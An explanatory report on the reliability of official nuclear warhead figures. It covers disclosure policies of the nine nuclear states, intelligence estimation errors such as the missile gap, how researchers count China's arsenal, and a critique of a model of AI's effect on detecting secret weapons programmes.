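# Can official figures on nuclear arsenals be trusted, and what do false figures do to treaty verification?

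## What governments publish about their nuclear weapons

Nine states have nuclear weapons: the United States, Russia, the United Kingdom, France, China, India, Pakistan, North Korea and Israel. *World nuclear forces*, the annual count published by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), estimates that they held about 12,187 warheads in January 2026 (Kristensen and Korda, 2026). Nobody could reach that number by adding up official figures, because six of the nine governments have never published a total, the United Kingdom and France have stopped publishing theirs, and the United States publishes its total intermittently.

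Even though a state can lie about its weapons, a published number is useful because others can test it. When a government states a figure, or gives a treaty partner a list of weapons and sites, inspectors or analysts using satellite images or old production records may later find that it is false. If the government discloses nothing, they have no claim to test. How useful a figure is depends mostly on what it covers and how much of it outsiders can check. The problem of how far to trust declared figures would also arise under an international agreement on AI, in which states would have to say how many advanced chips and data centres they have.

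### The terms

A nuclear *warhead* is the explosive device, whether it sits on a missile or inside a bomb that an aircraft drops. Its explosion starts in *fissile material*, which means plutonium or highly enriched uranium (HEU). The missile or bomber that carries the warhead is the *delivery vehicle*. Delivery vehicles are large, and satellites can photograph many of them. Warheads are much smaller and most are in storage, so outsiders generally know more about a country's missiles than about its warheads.

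A *deployed* warhead is on a missile or at a base with operational forces. The *military stockpile* consists of deployed warheads plus those in storage that the armed forces could still bring into use. The *total inventory* also includes retired warheads, which have left military service but have not yet been taken apart.

A *declaration* is a state's formal statement, to a treaty partner or an inspectorate, of what it holds and where. It is stricter than a published number, such as a US fact sheet on its stockpile, which gives no foreign government the right to come and count. A declaration is *correct* if everything in it is true, and *complete* if it leaves out nothing that it should include. Suppose a state lists a base with 40 missiles. If the base really has 60, the declaration is incorrect, and an inspector who visits can find that out. If the state also has a second base that it doesn't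 list, the declaration is incomplete even if every line in it is true, and it doesn't tell the inspector where to find that base.

Two kinds of outside knowledge help with this. *National technical means* are a state's own satellites, sensors and signals interception, which it uses to monitor other states without entering their territory. *Safeguards* are the accounting and inspection system that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) uses to check that nuclear material stays in peaceful use. Safeguards provide little information about existing arsenals. In an appendix to Kristensen and Korda's chapter, the International Panel on Fissile Materials, a group of independent experts, estimates that the world had about 1,240 tonnes of unirradiated highly enriched uranium at the start of 2025, of which only about 10 tonnes were under safeguards or comparable monitoring.

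### One arsenal, four totals

The American arsenal has the best public figures of any, but the total varies widely depending on which warheads are counted. *United States Nuclear Weapons 2026* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026) puts the deployed force at about 1,770 warheads: 400 on land-based missiles, roughly 970 on submarines, 300 at bomber bases and about 100 bombs at air bases in Europe. About 1,930 more are in storage, bringing the military stockpile to about 3,700. Adding about 1,342 retired warheads gives a total inventory of about 5,042.

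The fourth and lowest figure comes from New START, the 2010 treaty that limited American and Russian long-range nuclear forces. Under its counting rules, the United States reported 1,419 deployed warheads as of 1 March 2023. The rules counted one warhead for each deployed bomber, although American bombers do not normally carry any, and left out the weapons stored at bomber bases and the bombs in Europe. A US official who said "about 1,400" and a critic who said "more than 5,000" would therefore both have been right.

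The distinction between stockpile and inventory matters most when a government reports cuts. In 2024 the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which builds and dismantles American warheads, released a table of the stockpile for every year since 1962. The stockpile fell by 2,144 warheads in fiscal year 2007, from 7,853 to 5,709, but the United States dismantled only 545 that year. At least about 1,600 of the warheads removed from the stockpile therefore still existed at the end of the year, in a different category. The agency disclosed in a note under the table that the figures exclude retired weapons, but a reader who saw only the headline number would have thought that the country had destroyed more than a quarter of its arsenal in twelve months.

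Even for the United States, the largest of the four totals is shaky. NNSA put the number of retired warheads awaiting dismantlement at approximately 2,000 in September 2023, well above the researchers' 1,342 for early 2026. To get from one to the other, the United States would have had to dismantle around 290 warheads a year, and it managed 69 in fiscal year 2023. If that slow pace continued, the true total inventory would be nearer 5,600 than 5,042. (This is a rough calculation, and the official figure is itself round.)

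None of these totals includes warhead parts. Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2025) estimate in *Status of World Nuclear Forces* that the United States also stores roughly 20,000 plutonium cores from dismantled warheads. A treaty that counted only intact warheads would not cover any of these cores.

### Who has disclosed what

In December 1993, the United States released its stockpile numbers for the years up to 1961. *Increasing Transparency in the U.S. Nuclear Weapons Stockpile* (2010), a fact sheet the Obama administration published that May, gave the rest of the history, including a peak of 31,255 warheads at the end of fiscal year 1967 and a total of 5,113 in September 2009. The government released further figures until 2018, when it reported 3,822 warheads for September 2017. The first Trump administration then stopped the releases. Under American law, the Energy and Defense departments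 must both agree to declassify the stockpile number. According to the Federation of American Scientists, a research and advocacy group to which Kristensen and Korda also belong, the Energy Department did not object to release but the Defense Department did.

The Biden administration published the stockpile number again in October 2021, then withheld it for the next three years. In February 2024 it turned down a request for the September 2023 count, but later that year it released the figure, 3,748, which is still the latest. The stockpile had changed little over the years that the two administrations withheld, staying between 3,713 and 3,805 from 2018 to 2023.

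Britain gave ceilings for its whole stockpile. In 2010 the government said that it had no more than 225 warheads and would reduce them to no more than 180. As far as outsiders can tell, the cut never happened. In 2021 the government raised the ceiling to 260 and announced that it would no longer publish its operational stockpile or its numbers of deployed warheads and missiles, a policy it repeated in 2025. An estimate of 180 for the mid-2020s, based on the government's promise, would have been a fifth too low, even if every official statement about what Britain held at the time had been true.

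France followed in March 2026, when President Emmanuel Macron ordered an increase in the arsenal and, according to SIPRI's *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026), ended publication of the total. He had said in February 2020 that France had under 300 weapons. Anyone who wants to know the size of the increase will have to rely on outside estimates.

Russia has never published a total for its nuclear arsenal. Under New START, it exchanged figures with the United States on deployed long-range weapons. Those figures never included shorter-range weapons, of which Russia has an estimated 1,794. Moscow suspended its participation in February 2023, Washington published its last treaty numbers that May, and the treaty expired in February 2026 with nothing to replace it. The nearest thing to an official Russian total is now an American figure. In March 2026, the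 head of US Strategic Command told Congress that Russia had approximately 4,600 warheads in its stockpile. Kristensen and Korda estimate 4,400, a difference almost the size of the British arsenal.

The other five have disclosed even less. China "has never publicly disclosed the size of its nuclear arsenal" (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026*, 2026), and since about 2017 it has also stopped reporting its civilian plutonium to the IAEA. Israel does not acknowledge having nuclear weapons. North Korea promises "exponential" growth but gives no starting number. India and Pakistan publish no totals, and Western governments do not publish figures on them either. In *Pentagon Slams Door On Nuclear Weapons Stockpile Transparency*, the Federation of American Scientists listed these five and Russia as the governments that had released nothing about the size or history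 of their arsenals, and the list has not changed. As of July 2026, no government appears to have published or withdrawn a total since France's withdrawal.

The table gives Kristensen and Korda's estimates for January 2026. The last column shows how far an official number supports each row.

| State | Deployed | Military stockpile | Total inventory | Official basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1,770 | 3,700 | 5,042 | Yes: exact stockpile count to September 2023 |
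| Russia | 1,796 | 4,400 | 5,420 | Part: treaty figures for deployed long-range weapons, now lapsed |
| China | 34 | 620 | 620 | None |
| France | 280 | 290 | 370 | Part: "under 300" in 2020, withdrawn 2026 |
| United Kingdom | 120 | 225 | 225 | Part: ceilings only since 2021 |
| India | 12 | 190 | 190 | None |
| Pakistan | 0 | 170 | 170 | None |
| Israel | 0 | 90 | 90 | None |
| North Korea | 0 | 60 | 60 | None |
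| World | 4,012 | 9,745 | 12,187 | |

Six states have never published a total, and they account for 5,530 of the 9,745 stockpiled warheads, or 57 per cent. Researchers estimate those states' stockpiles mainly from what they can see of missiles, aircraft and bases and from how much fissile material each country has probably made. The final digits of the world total are meaningless because it adds an American figure calculated to the single warhead to an Israeli figure that is a round guess.

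A change in an estimate from one year to the next also may not reflect a change in the arsenal. The estimate for Russia's stockpile rose from 4,309 to 4,400 during 2025, largely because the researchers reassessed its shorter-range weapons. France's listed total inventory rose from 290 to 370 without France building anything, because the new table includes up to 80 old submarine warheads that the previous year's table left out and that were probably still waiting for dismantlement.

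### Five ways a figure can mislead

The main problem with the public record is the figures that governments don't publish. They have several reasons for withholding them. An enemy who does not know how many warheads a country has will find it harder to plan an attack that destroys them all, and some officials see no reason to disclose while rivals do not. If Israel published a number, it would end its policy of not admitting to the weapons. The Federation of American Scientists argues in *United States Discloses Nuclear Warhead Numbers; Restores Nuclear Transparency* that secrecy does more harm than good, because it breeds mistrust and pushes other states to plan for the worst case. Secrecy also exposes a government to the charge of hypocrisy, and the federation's *Trump Administration Again Refuses To Disclose Nuclear Weapons Stockpile Size* pointed out that Washington was attacking China's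 secrecy while hiding its own total. The federation has an interest here because it campaigns for disclosure, but its case looks strong for the United States, since it is hard to see how an adversary could have used the news that the stockpile had changed by a few dozen warheads. The case is weaker for a state with 60 or 90 warheads, where an attacker might hope to find every one.

A narrow definition lets a government publish a number that is true but misleading. The motive may be innocent, since treaties tend to count what the other side can verify, and a missile in a silo is easier to verify than a bomb in a bunker. It may also be vanity or diplomacy. The choice of starting year can mislead in much the same way. NNSA introduced its 2024 figures with an 88 per cent reduction since 1967, but the reduction between 2017 and 2023 was 2 per cent. *Current American Nuclear Warhead Inventory Numbers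 Revealed*, a news report in The War Zone, judged that the agency had very likely picked its figures to draw attention to the long decline and away from the recent slowdown.

Honest mistakes also produce false figures, and they are not rare. The 2024 release first went out with a faulty chart that failed to show a drop of 1,133 warheads between 2012 and 2023, and the agency later replaced it. Independent researchers make mistakes too. Kristensen and colleagues give the world total for the start of 2026 as 12,187 in one paragraph of their overview and 12,321 in another. Such mistakes are harmless in a press release but more awkward in a declaration to a treaty partner, who has to decide whether a wrong number is a clerk's mistake or an attempt to cheat when either could produce it.

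States exaggerate when they want to frighten someone. President Alexander Lukashenko of Belarus said in December 2024 that his country hosted dozens of Russian nuclear weapons. By the end of 2025, a depot near the town of Asipovichy had extra fences, air-defence positions and a rail transfer point, all consistent with such a deployment, but as of January 2026 Kristensen and Korda knew of no conclusive public images of the warheads. The claim may be true, but it could frighten others even if it were false, which is a reason to want better evidence than Lukashenko's word.

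Governments can also exaggerate a rival's arsenal, to win money for their own forces or because their analysts assume the worst. Kristensen and colleagues warn that official American statements about China rarely come with evidence and can reflect worst-case thinking. Chinese officials go further and call the Pentagon's reports sensationalised. Their complaint would be more credible if China published its own figure or said more about the three large fields of missile silos it has built, which it has barely acknowledged.

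Deliberate understatement is the kind of false figure that matters most for a treaty. A state may want to keep weapons that an agreement obliges it to give up, or to build more without alarming its neighbours into doing the same. It can describe thousands of warheads accurately, open their storage sites to inspectors, and leave a few hundred off the list. Every entry in its declaration would then be correct, but the declaration would be incomplete. Outside estimates are unlikely to expose an omission of that size. If Russia declared 4,400 warheads and hid another 200, its declaration would match SIPRI's estimate exactly, even though its real stockpile of 4,600 would match US Strategic Command's.

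## How intelligence agencies count another state's weapons, and where they went wrong

Most warheads are out of sight, so intelligence agencies estimate their number from missiles, launchers and factories. These estimates combine observations with assumptions, and most of the large errors on the public record came from the assumptions.

### From launchers to warheads

Analysts usually start with satellite photographs, which they search for missile silos, submarines, bomber bases and storage bunkers, and for the plants that make missiles and fissile material. A missile on a test flight radios data to its engineers, and if a foreign listening station picks up this telemetry, analysts can learn about the missile's range, stages and failures. Human sources may supply documents on production, how missile units are organised and how quickly they could fire.

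The analysts then multiply. In simplified form, the sum is

$$W \approx \sum_i L_i \, n_i \, w_i + S$$

where $L_i$ is the number of launchers of type $i$, $n_i$ is the share of them that have a nuclear role, $w_i$ is the number of warheads per launcher, and $S$ covers everything in storage. Satellites are good at $L$ and poor at the rest.

| Quantity | Main evidence | Observed or assumed |
|---|---|---|
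| Fixed launchers | Satellite photographs | Mostly observed |
| Missile range and accuracy | Telemetry from test flights | Inferred from observed tests |
| Share of launchers with a nuclear role | Training, storage sites, doctrine | Mostly assumed if the launcher can also fire conventional weapons |
| Warheads per missile | Test flights, treaty data if there are any | Maximum load partly observed, actual load assumed |
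| Warheads in storage | Bunkers, fissile material production | Mostly assumed |
| Future forces | Construction sites, factory capacity, judgements about intentions | Assumed, beyond what is already under construction |

Estimates of China's arsenal depend heavily on what analysts assume about its new silos. General Anthony Cotton, then head of US Strategic Command, told the Senate in 2025 that China had 320 of them in its western deserts and plains. The same photographs of these silos are compatible with 320 warheads if every silo holds a missile with one warhead, 960 if each missile carries three, and about 107 if two-thirds of the silos are empty and the remaining missiles carry one each.

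*Nuclear Weapons Systems in China* (1984), a declassified report by the US Defense Intelligence Agency, illustrates these steps. Analysts put the Chinese stockpile at 150 to 160 warheads while acknowledging that "no direct evidence exists on the actual size" of it. They matched China's 29 nuclear tests to its missiles by date and explosive power, and assumed that every deployed missile of four types had a warhead. They also measured the floor space of Chinese factories on overhead images and found room to make more weapons than they believed China had. They did not raise their estimate, because they thought China's leaders were building only as many weapons as they felt they needed. That may well have been right, but it was a judgement about the leaders' intentions, which the images could not confirm.

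A treaty can replace one of the assumptions with a reported number. In *Russian nuclear weapons, 2026*, Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2026) describe how they used Russia's total of deployed warheads, from New START data, to estimate the likely load on each type of missile. Russia's last update, for September 2022, gave 1,549 warheads on 540 launchers, one warhead below the treaty limit. By January 2025 the US State Department could no longer determine whether Russia had kept to the limit during 2024, but thought Russia might have exceeded it by a small number for part of the year.

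### The missile gap

The best-documented failure of the method began in August 1957, when the Soviet Union announced that it had tested an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM) that could reach the United States. It launched the first two satellites within weeks. On 5 February 1959, the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, announced that his country had "organized the mass production of intercontinental ballistic missiles". CIA analysts accepted his claim as fact in a paper that June, according to *Closing the Missile Gap*, a CIA history (Parkinson and Potter, 2011). They had seen many missile tests, but nobody had identified an operational launch site.

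In February 1960 the US Intelligence Board, a committee of the heads of the American agencies, approved an estimate of Soviet missile numbers based on this evidence, *Soviet Capabilities for Strategic Attack Through Mid-1964*. Its foreword acknowledges that the critical feature was a judgement about how large a force the Soviet leaders wanted. The analysts calculated that 400 to 500 missiles on launchers in mid-1961 would let the Soviet Union severely damage American bomber bases. They saw no sign of the crash programme needed to build such a force, so they settled on 140 to 200. According to Parkinson and Potter, the low end matched the output of one missile plant and the high end that of two.

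The table sets the projections beside the number of launchers that later analysis found.

| Middle of | Board's projection | Air Force's projection | Actual launchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 35 | 35 | 4 |
| 1961 | 140–200 | 185 | 4 |
| 1962 | 250–350 | 385 | 38 |
| 1963 | 350–450 | 640 | 91 |

The Air Force's higher figures came from a formal dissent by its intelligence chief, Major General James Walsh. He thought the Soviet leaders wanted "decisive military superiority" rather than just a force that could deter attack, and he projected 880 missiles on launchers by mid-1964. The Army and Navy expected fewer missiles, but their figure of about 140 for mid-1961 was still 35 times the actual number.

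The lack of launch sites worried the CIA. In early 1960 a group from several agencies reviewed about 95 suspected locations and could not confirm any operational missiles outside the Soviet test range at Tyuratam. CIA analysts estimated that a force of 500 missiles would have needed up to 500,000 construction workers, and they found no trace of such an effort. The Air Force concluded that American intelligence was failing to find the evidence. Neither side could prove its case while large parts of the Soviet Union remained unphotographed, because the search could have come up empty whether the sites were undiscovered or did not exist. An inspector judging whether a declaration is complete faces the same difficulty.

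On 1 May 1960 the Soviet Union shot down an American U-2 spy plane on its way to photograph suspected missile sites, which ended the flights over Soviet territory. That August, US intelligence agencies disagreed about how many missiles the Soviet Union would have by mid-1963. The Army and Navy forecast 200, the director of the CIA 400 and the Air Force 700.

Later that month an American CORONA satellite returned the first usable photographs of the Soviet Union from space. In the spring of 1961 Oleg Penkovsky, a colonel in Soviet military intelligence spying for Britain and the United States, told his handlers that the missile gap was a bluff. By the summer, satellite images showed Soviet launch complexes still under construction. In the US Intelligence Board's *National Intelligence Estimate, NIE 11–8/1–61* (1961), issued that September, the agencies cut their estimate of the current Soviet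 force to between 10 and 25 launchers. They had good coverage of only a little more than half of the areas where missiles were most likely to be, and the upper figure allowed for sites they had missed. The Air Force dissented again, estimating about 50.

American analysts had correctly tracked the continuing tests of the first Soviet ICBM but wrongly assumed that mass deployment would follow. The missile flew well, but it was huge, needed an enormous amount of support equipment, and used a fuel that could not stay in it for long. The board now believed that in about 1958 Soviet leaders had decided to deploy only a few and wait for a smaller model.

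Other numbers in the September 1961 estimate were much more accurate. The board expected 75 to 125 ICBM launchers in mid-1963, and the Soviet Union had 91. Analysts could make this forecast because photographs now showed which complexes were under construction, and they knew that each took about two years to build. Their count of 250 to 300 medium-range launchers, most of them within reach of Europe, barely changed from the previous estimate, although they had wrongly thought that these missiles were mobile.

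The CIA's short online history *What was the Missile Gap?* describes the old estimates as "reasonable, although erroneous". Inferring deployment from tests was reasonable, but the range of 140 to 200 was much harder to defend, because it was far too narrow for analysts who had not yet found any deployed missiles.

### Right about the number, wrong about the missiles

Satellites largely solved the problem of counting silos. *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't* (Podvig, 2008) compared American estimates from the 1970s and 1980s with papers from Soviet archives and found that US intelligence knew the number of Soviet missiles well but overestimated their accuracy. The error mattered because a warhead has to land close to a concrete silo to destroy it, and many Americans feared that the Soviet Union would soon be able to wipe out their land-based missiles in a first strike.

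Missile accuracy is usually measured as the distance from the target within which half of the warheads land. In 1974 US agencies estimated this at about 470 metres for the newest Soviet missiles. Team B, a panel set up in 1976 to provide an alternative assessment of the intelligence, challenged that estimate, and later official estimates assumed about 400 metres. When the Soviet Union began testing improved versions in 1977, the agencies credited them with 220 to 280 metres. Soviet planners, using their own flight tests, put the figure at 350 to 400 metres. Podvig calculates that the Soviet force was barely as capable of destroying silos in 1991 as American intelligence had thought it was a decade earlier.

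Forecasts of warhead numbers also ran high. Some American projections from the 1970s gave the Soviet Union as many as 14,000 ICBM warheads by the mid-1980s. The missile counts and warhead loads in Podvig's tables work out at roughly 6,400 for 1985. Some CIA analysts doubted the later forecasts too. Douglas MacEachin, in *CIA Assessments of the Soviet Union*, recounts that the agency's Soviet office, which he then ran, tried to dissent from the 1986 projections because the forces in them would have cost more than Mikhail Gorbachev's economic plans allowed. (MacEachin was defending the office's record, but the point about cost was a good one.)

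### The stockpile that was larger than anyone thought

In 1993 Russia's atomic energy minister, Viktor Mikhailov, said that the Soviet arsenal had peaked at 45,000 warheads in 1986. The Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Arsenal Was Larger Than U.S. Thought*, summarising a New York Times report, put this 12,000 above the generally accepted figure. Mikhailov also said that Russia had more than 1,200 tonnes of highly enriched uranium, over twice the common estimate. The United States had recently agreed to buy 500 tonnes of it, apparently believing this was most of the supply, but it was only about 40 per cent if Mikhailov was right.

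This is the most important known underestimate, the opposite of the missile gap, but it is less clear who made the error. The accepted figure of 33,000 matches a count by the Natural Resources Defense Council, a private American group that favoured disarmament. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Reported Phasing Out Older Warheads*, the group's total included about 11,300 short-range land weapons, 3,500 short-range naval weapons and 4,100 weapons for air and missile defence. The count was for around the end of the 1980s, when Moscow was already retiring old warheads quickly, so part of the difference of 12,000 may come from comparing two different years.

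The official American view at the time is harder to establish. The National Security Archive's *3429 Soviet Nuclear Warheads Outside Russia at End of USSR in 1991* quotes Defense Secretary Dick Cheney, who in December 1991 assumed there were 25,000 to 30,000 Soviet weapons and called it a ballpark figure. That was five years after the peak, so it does not show what US intelligence had believed about 1986. The uranium purchase is better evidence that the government had underestimated the stockpile, since it was spending money on the basis of its estimate.

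Mikhailov's figure is only partly corroborated. He ran the weapons complex as a minister, so he was in a position to know, but he was also selling uranium to a buyer that was considering a larger purchase, and he gave the figure to a newspaper, not in a formal declaration. His uranium figure cannot confirm his warhead figure, because both came from him. Twelve years later, the Carnegie Endowment (2005) put the 1986 peak at over 40,700, which is closer to Mikhailov's 45,000 than to the earlier estimate of 33,000. It seems safe to say that the Soviet Union had many thousands more warheads than outsiders had thought, but it is still uncertain whether the peak was 41,000 or 45,000.

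### China: forecasts that failed, and one that did not

The same 1984 report that estimated 150 to 160 Chinese warheads also made poor forecasts. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *DIA Estimates For Chinese Nuclear Warheads* (2019), the report projected 596 warheads for 1989 and 818 for 1994. (A table in the report put the stockpile at the time at 360, more than double the number in the text.) Kristensen (2006) judged the 1994 forecast 100 per cent too high. But China has never published a total, so that judgment rests on another estimate, of about 409 warheads. The federation's estimate for 2019 was only 290, so unless China had cut its arsenal in between, the estimate of 409 was also too high.

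In 1999 the Defense Intelligence Agency made another forecast, that China would have 358 to 464 warheads by 2020. This also looked too high in May 2019, when the agency's director, Lieutenant General Robert Ashley, put the current number in "the low couple of hundreds". Ashley then predicted that China would at least double its stockpile over the next decade. The federation replied that the agency's record of worst-case predictions gave good reason to be sceptical.

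Ashley was right, and if anything too cautious. Kristensen and Korda estimated that China had about 600 warheads in January 2025, more than double the federation's figure of 290 from less than six years earlier. The federation would have done better to give more weight to what China was building than to the agency's 1984 error.

The United States currently forecasts that China will have over 1,000 warheads by 2030, which Cotton repeated in 2025. Kristensen and Korda estimate that the stockpile grew by only about 20 during 2025, to 620. To reach 1,000 by January 2030, China would have to add about 95 a year, nearly five times their estimate for 2025. That is possible if it fills the new silos quickly or puts several warheads on each missile. The Pentagon assessed in December 2025 that more than 100 of the silos already held missiles.

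The National Institute for Public Policy (2024), a hawkish research group, argued that both the Pentagon and the federation significantly underestimated China's arsenal. It cited testimony to Congress that the intelligence agencies had engaged in "threat deflation" for a generation and that China might overtake the United States by 2030 or sooner. To match the American stockpile of about 3,700 warheads by then, China would have to add roughly 3,000 in four years. Kristensen and Korda expect China's stockpile to remain much smaller than America's, and the known silos could not account for such an increase unless each missile carried a very large number of warheads.

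### Russia: two estimates that agree for a reason

Russia's short-range, or tactical, nuclear weapons are the hardest part of any current arsenal to count. Nearly all the missiles, ships and aircraft that could deliver them can also carry conventional weapons, so analysts can infer little about the number of warheads from the number of launchers. Many of the warheads are also decades old, and outsiders do not know which Russia has retired. For several years the US government has therefore given a range of 1,000 to 2,000 warheads, down from 2,000 to 4,000 about fifteen years ago.

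A range that wide is a weak test of a declaration. If Russia had 1,900 tactical warheads and declared 1,300, the figure would fall well within the American range but omit almost a third of the weapons.

In March 2026, Strategic Command gave a total of 4,600 warheads, with 2,600 for long-range forces and "up to 2,000" for shorter-range ones. Kristensen and Korda's estimate of 4,400 is only partly independent support for this total. The researchers already had about 2,600 long-range warheads, which matches the official figure because the two sides have similar evidence. But Kristensen and colleagues explain that the official total led them to raise their estimate of tactical warheads, in which they do not have high confidence, and this is largely why the two sides agree on tactical weapons.

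They themselves warn that governments and researchers can go on citing each other until a guess looks like a consensus, and that much of the information in the debate about Russia comes from the US military. A small example came in April 2026, when Gebara (2026) described Russia's tactical stockpile as "approximately 2,000" in written testimony to a House subcommittee. Strategic Command had given that number in March as an upper limit.

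Sources also disagree about how new the March disclosure was. Kristensen and colleagues call it the first time in more than three decades that the US government has said how many warheads it believes Russia has. But a different paper from the National Institute for Public Policy (2024) cites an official 2012 range of 4,000 to 6,500 warheads. The Arms Control Association's *Pentagon Review to Assess Strategic Numbers* makes the safer claim that Strategic Command had never before disclosed its own estimate.

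The command's forecasting record on Russia is mixed at best. In 2020 its commander predicted a significant increase in Russian tactical weapons. Six years later, the State Department reported no signs of a large-scale increase.

### Do agencies exaggerate to win money?

The missile gap is the strongest evidence that the military services' interests influenced their estimates. Parkinson and Potter counted 36 dissenting footnotes in the August 1960 estimate and concluded that the dissents served the short-term interests of the individual services. The Air Force, which would have received money for bombers and missiles to counter a large Soviet force, gave the highest numbers each time. The Army and Navy, which competed with it for funds, gave the lowest.

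But the budget motive explains which agencies gave higher estimates better than it explains why the estimates were wrong. The CIA had no missiles to buy, yet its director chose an estimate of 400 for mid-1963, more than four times the real number. All the agencies had seen the same tests, and nearly all had made the same assumption about deployment. The services could also cooperate. In the National Security Agency's *Reflections on the Soviet Strategic Missile Threat of 1960*, a former analyst at the agency, which intercepts foreign signals, recalls joining a group that reviewed about six suspected launch sites a day under an Air Force chairman. The analyst writes that its members managed to set aside their agencies' parochial positions.

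The underestimates are also evidence that intelligence agencies do not always exaggerate threats. An agency that always exaggerated would not have let its government treat 500 tonnes of Russian uranium as most of the supply. Ashley's forecast for China, if wrong, was too low. In 2012, the head of Strategic Command publicly rejected rumours that China had thousands of hidden warheads and kept to a figure of several hundred. But the agencies' 2002 estimate that Iraq was rebuilding its weapons programmes badly overstated the threat.

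In this small sample, the exaggerations mostly concern future forces and the quality of weapons, where analysts have to guess at intentions. The largest underestimate concerns material and warheads that already existed and were easy to hide. Worst-case thinking probably explains more of the exaggerations than greed does, because analysts can expect more blame for missing a real threat than for warning of one that never arrives. But assuming the worst does not help them find hidden stockpiles.

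Forecasts are also hard to grade because they can change what they predict. A chapter of *Watching the Bear*, the CIA's retrospective on its Soviet analysis, criticises the old estimates for almost never considering that American assessments, and the weapons built in response, would affect what the Soviet Union did next. China may be a later example. In 1999 the Defense Intelligence Agency predicted that American missile defences would push China to build more ICBMs, and the federation accepts that this has partly come true.

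### Will AI help the side that hides or the side that looks?

Within about a year, CORONA changed the balance between hiding weapons and finding them. Allison and Herzog (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation*, ask whether AI could change it again for secret programmes in states that do not yet have nuclear weapons. AI might help such a state design a weapon or make parts with fewer specialists and smaller factories. It might also help inspectors and intelligence agencies search satellite images, trade records and sensor data.

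They give concealment a score $P$, which starts at 20, and detection a score $D$, which starts at 50. The chance of detecting a secret programme is

$$\Pr(\text{detection}) = 0.10 + \frac{0.90}{1+e^{0.4(P-D)}}$$

so detection is almost certain while $D$ is far ahead, has a 55 per cent chance when the scores are level, and falls towards 10 per cent as concealment pulls away. States begin secret programmes at a rate of 0.05 a year, or one every twenty years. Concealment improves along an S-shaped curve with a ceiling of 120, and in its early stage doubles every 36, 25 or 7 months depending on how fast AI advances. Detection improves in two small steps, by 5 points in year 3 and 4 points in year 7.

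Allison and Herzog also test a "moonshot", in which governments invest early and detection improves by 32 points in three steps. In another variation, a large advantage for concealment leads more states to attempt a secret programme, which can raise the rate of attempts up to fourfold. The table gives the resulting chance of at least one undetected programme within ten years.

| AI progress | Basic case | With moonshot | With more attempts | With both |
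|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limited (36 months) | 16% | 0% | 16% | 0% |
| Disruptive (25 months) | 23% | 12% | 30% | 12% |
| Transformative (7 months) | 33% | 32% | 76% | 59% |

They conclude that better detection can contain the risk if AI progress is moderate but not if it is very fast, in which case governments would have to restrict the technology or reduce states' reasons for wanting the bomb. This is a useful way to lay out the problem, but the conclusion comes almost entirely from the inputs. In the fastest scenario, concealment rises towards 120 while detection is only 82 even with the moonshot, so detection is bound to fall short. In the model, faster AI also doesn't improve detection unless governments launch the moonshot, which is the same size in all three scenarios. If AI improved detection as quickly as concealment, the result could be the opposite.

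Some of the model's inputs have evidence behind them. Detection has tended to improve in jumps after a crisis, as with CORONA in 1960 and the wider inspection powers that followed the discovery of Iraq's secret programme in 1991. The assumed rate of attempts has weaker support. Allison and Herzog assume that ten technically advanced states each have a 0.5 per cent chance of starting a secret programme in any year, which together gives about 0.05 programmes a year. They compare this with the four programmes exposed since 1991. Two of those began earlier, and the remaining two give a rate of about 0.06 a year. But that rate leaves out programmes that were never discovered, which are the ones the model is about.

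The seven-month doubling time has the weakest connection to the subject. It comes from the pace of general AI capabilities and doesn't show how quickly a state would get better at hiding a uranium enrichment plant. Such a plant still needs equipment, power and a building. Allison and Herzog present the model as a heuristic, not a prediction, so the percentages in the table should not be read as forecasts.

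## How independent researchers estimate arsenals, and how close they have come

The best-known public counts of nuclear weapons come from a team of four at the Federation of American Scientists: Hans Kristensen, Matt Korda, Eliana Johns and Mackenzie Knight-Boyle. They multiply launchers by warheads per launcher and add the warheads in storage, much as an intelligence agency does, but without spies, intercepted signals or military satellites. They publish their results in the Nuclear Notebook, a column the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* has carried since 1987, and Kristensen and Korda also use them in SIPRI's annual chapter.

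### How the count works

The researchers list every type of missile, submarine and aircraft that could carry a nuclear weapon and count the launchers of each. They rely mostly on commercial satellite images. China's missile bases, for example, increasingly follow standard layouts, so the number of garages at a base suggests how many mobile launchers it has. Parades, state media and other analysts' work fill some of the gaps.

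Researchers then assign a number of warheads to each launcher. They use treaty data where available, and otherwise rely on official remarks, what they know of the missile's design, and their own judgement. Many launchers can also fire conventional weapons, so the researchers must decide what share has a nuclear role.

Researchers then add spares, reserves and warheads made for missiles that have not yet entered service. *U.S. nuclear forces, 2010* (Norris and Kristensen, 2010) attributed 2,468 warheads to American missiles, bombers and short-range forces, and another 2,600 or so to the reserve. More than half of the stockpile was therefore in the reserve, where there are no launchers to count.

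Finally, they compare the total with other evidence, such as fissile material, budgets, leaks and what officials tell them. In a 2021 commentary on its sources, SIPRI acknowledges relying on private conversations with officials, some of whom want to remain anonymous. Readers cannot check this evidence. The figure of 34 deployed Chinese warheads, for instance, depends partly on what US officials privately told Kristensen and Korda about submarine patrols.

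The same commentary warns about news reports that copy one another. Some media claimed that China's modified Type 094 submarine carried 16 missiles, but satellite images showed 12 launch tubes.

The United States publishes a large amount about its nuclear budgets and programmes. Britain, France and Russia publish some, China, India and Pakistan very little, and Israel and North Korea generally nothing. Researchers' confidence in their estimates follows roughly the same order. It is highest for the United States, Britain and France, followed by Russia, then China, and lowest for India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea.

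### China in 2026, line by line

China is a useful example because outsiders can see many of its launchers but have no official total. The table is adapted from one in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (July 2026), with two small groups of old missiles merged.

| Weapon | Launchers | Warheads assumed | Total warheads |
|---|---|---|---|
| DF-26 intermediate-range missile | 300 | 1 each on a third of launchers | 100 |
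| DF-5A and DF-5C ICBMs | 11 | 1 each | 11 |
| DF-5B ICBM | 12 | 5 each | 60 |
| DF-31A and DF-31AG mobile ICBMs | 104 | 1 each | 104 |
| DF-31B ICBM in the new silos | 320 | 1 each for just under half | 150 |
| DF-41 mobile ICBM | 28 | 3 each | 84 |
| JL-3 missile on six submarines | 72 | 1 each | 72 |
| H-6N bomber | 20 | 1 each | 20 |
| Subtotal | 867 | | 601 |
| Made for weapons still entering service | | | 19 |
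| Total | | | 620 |

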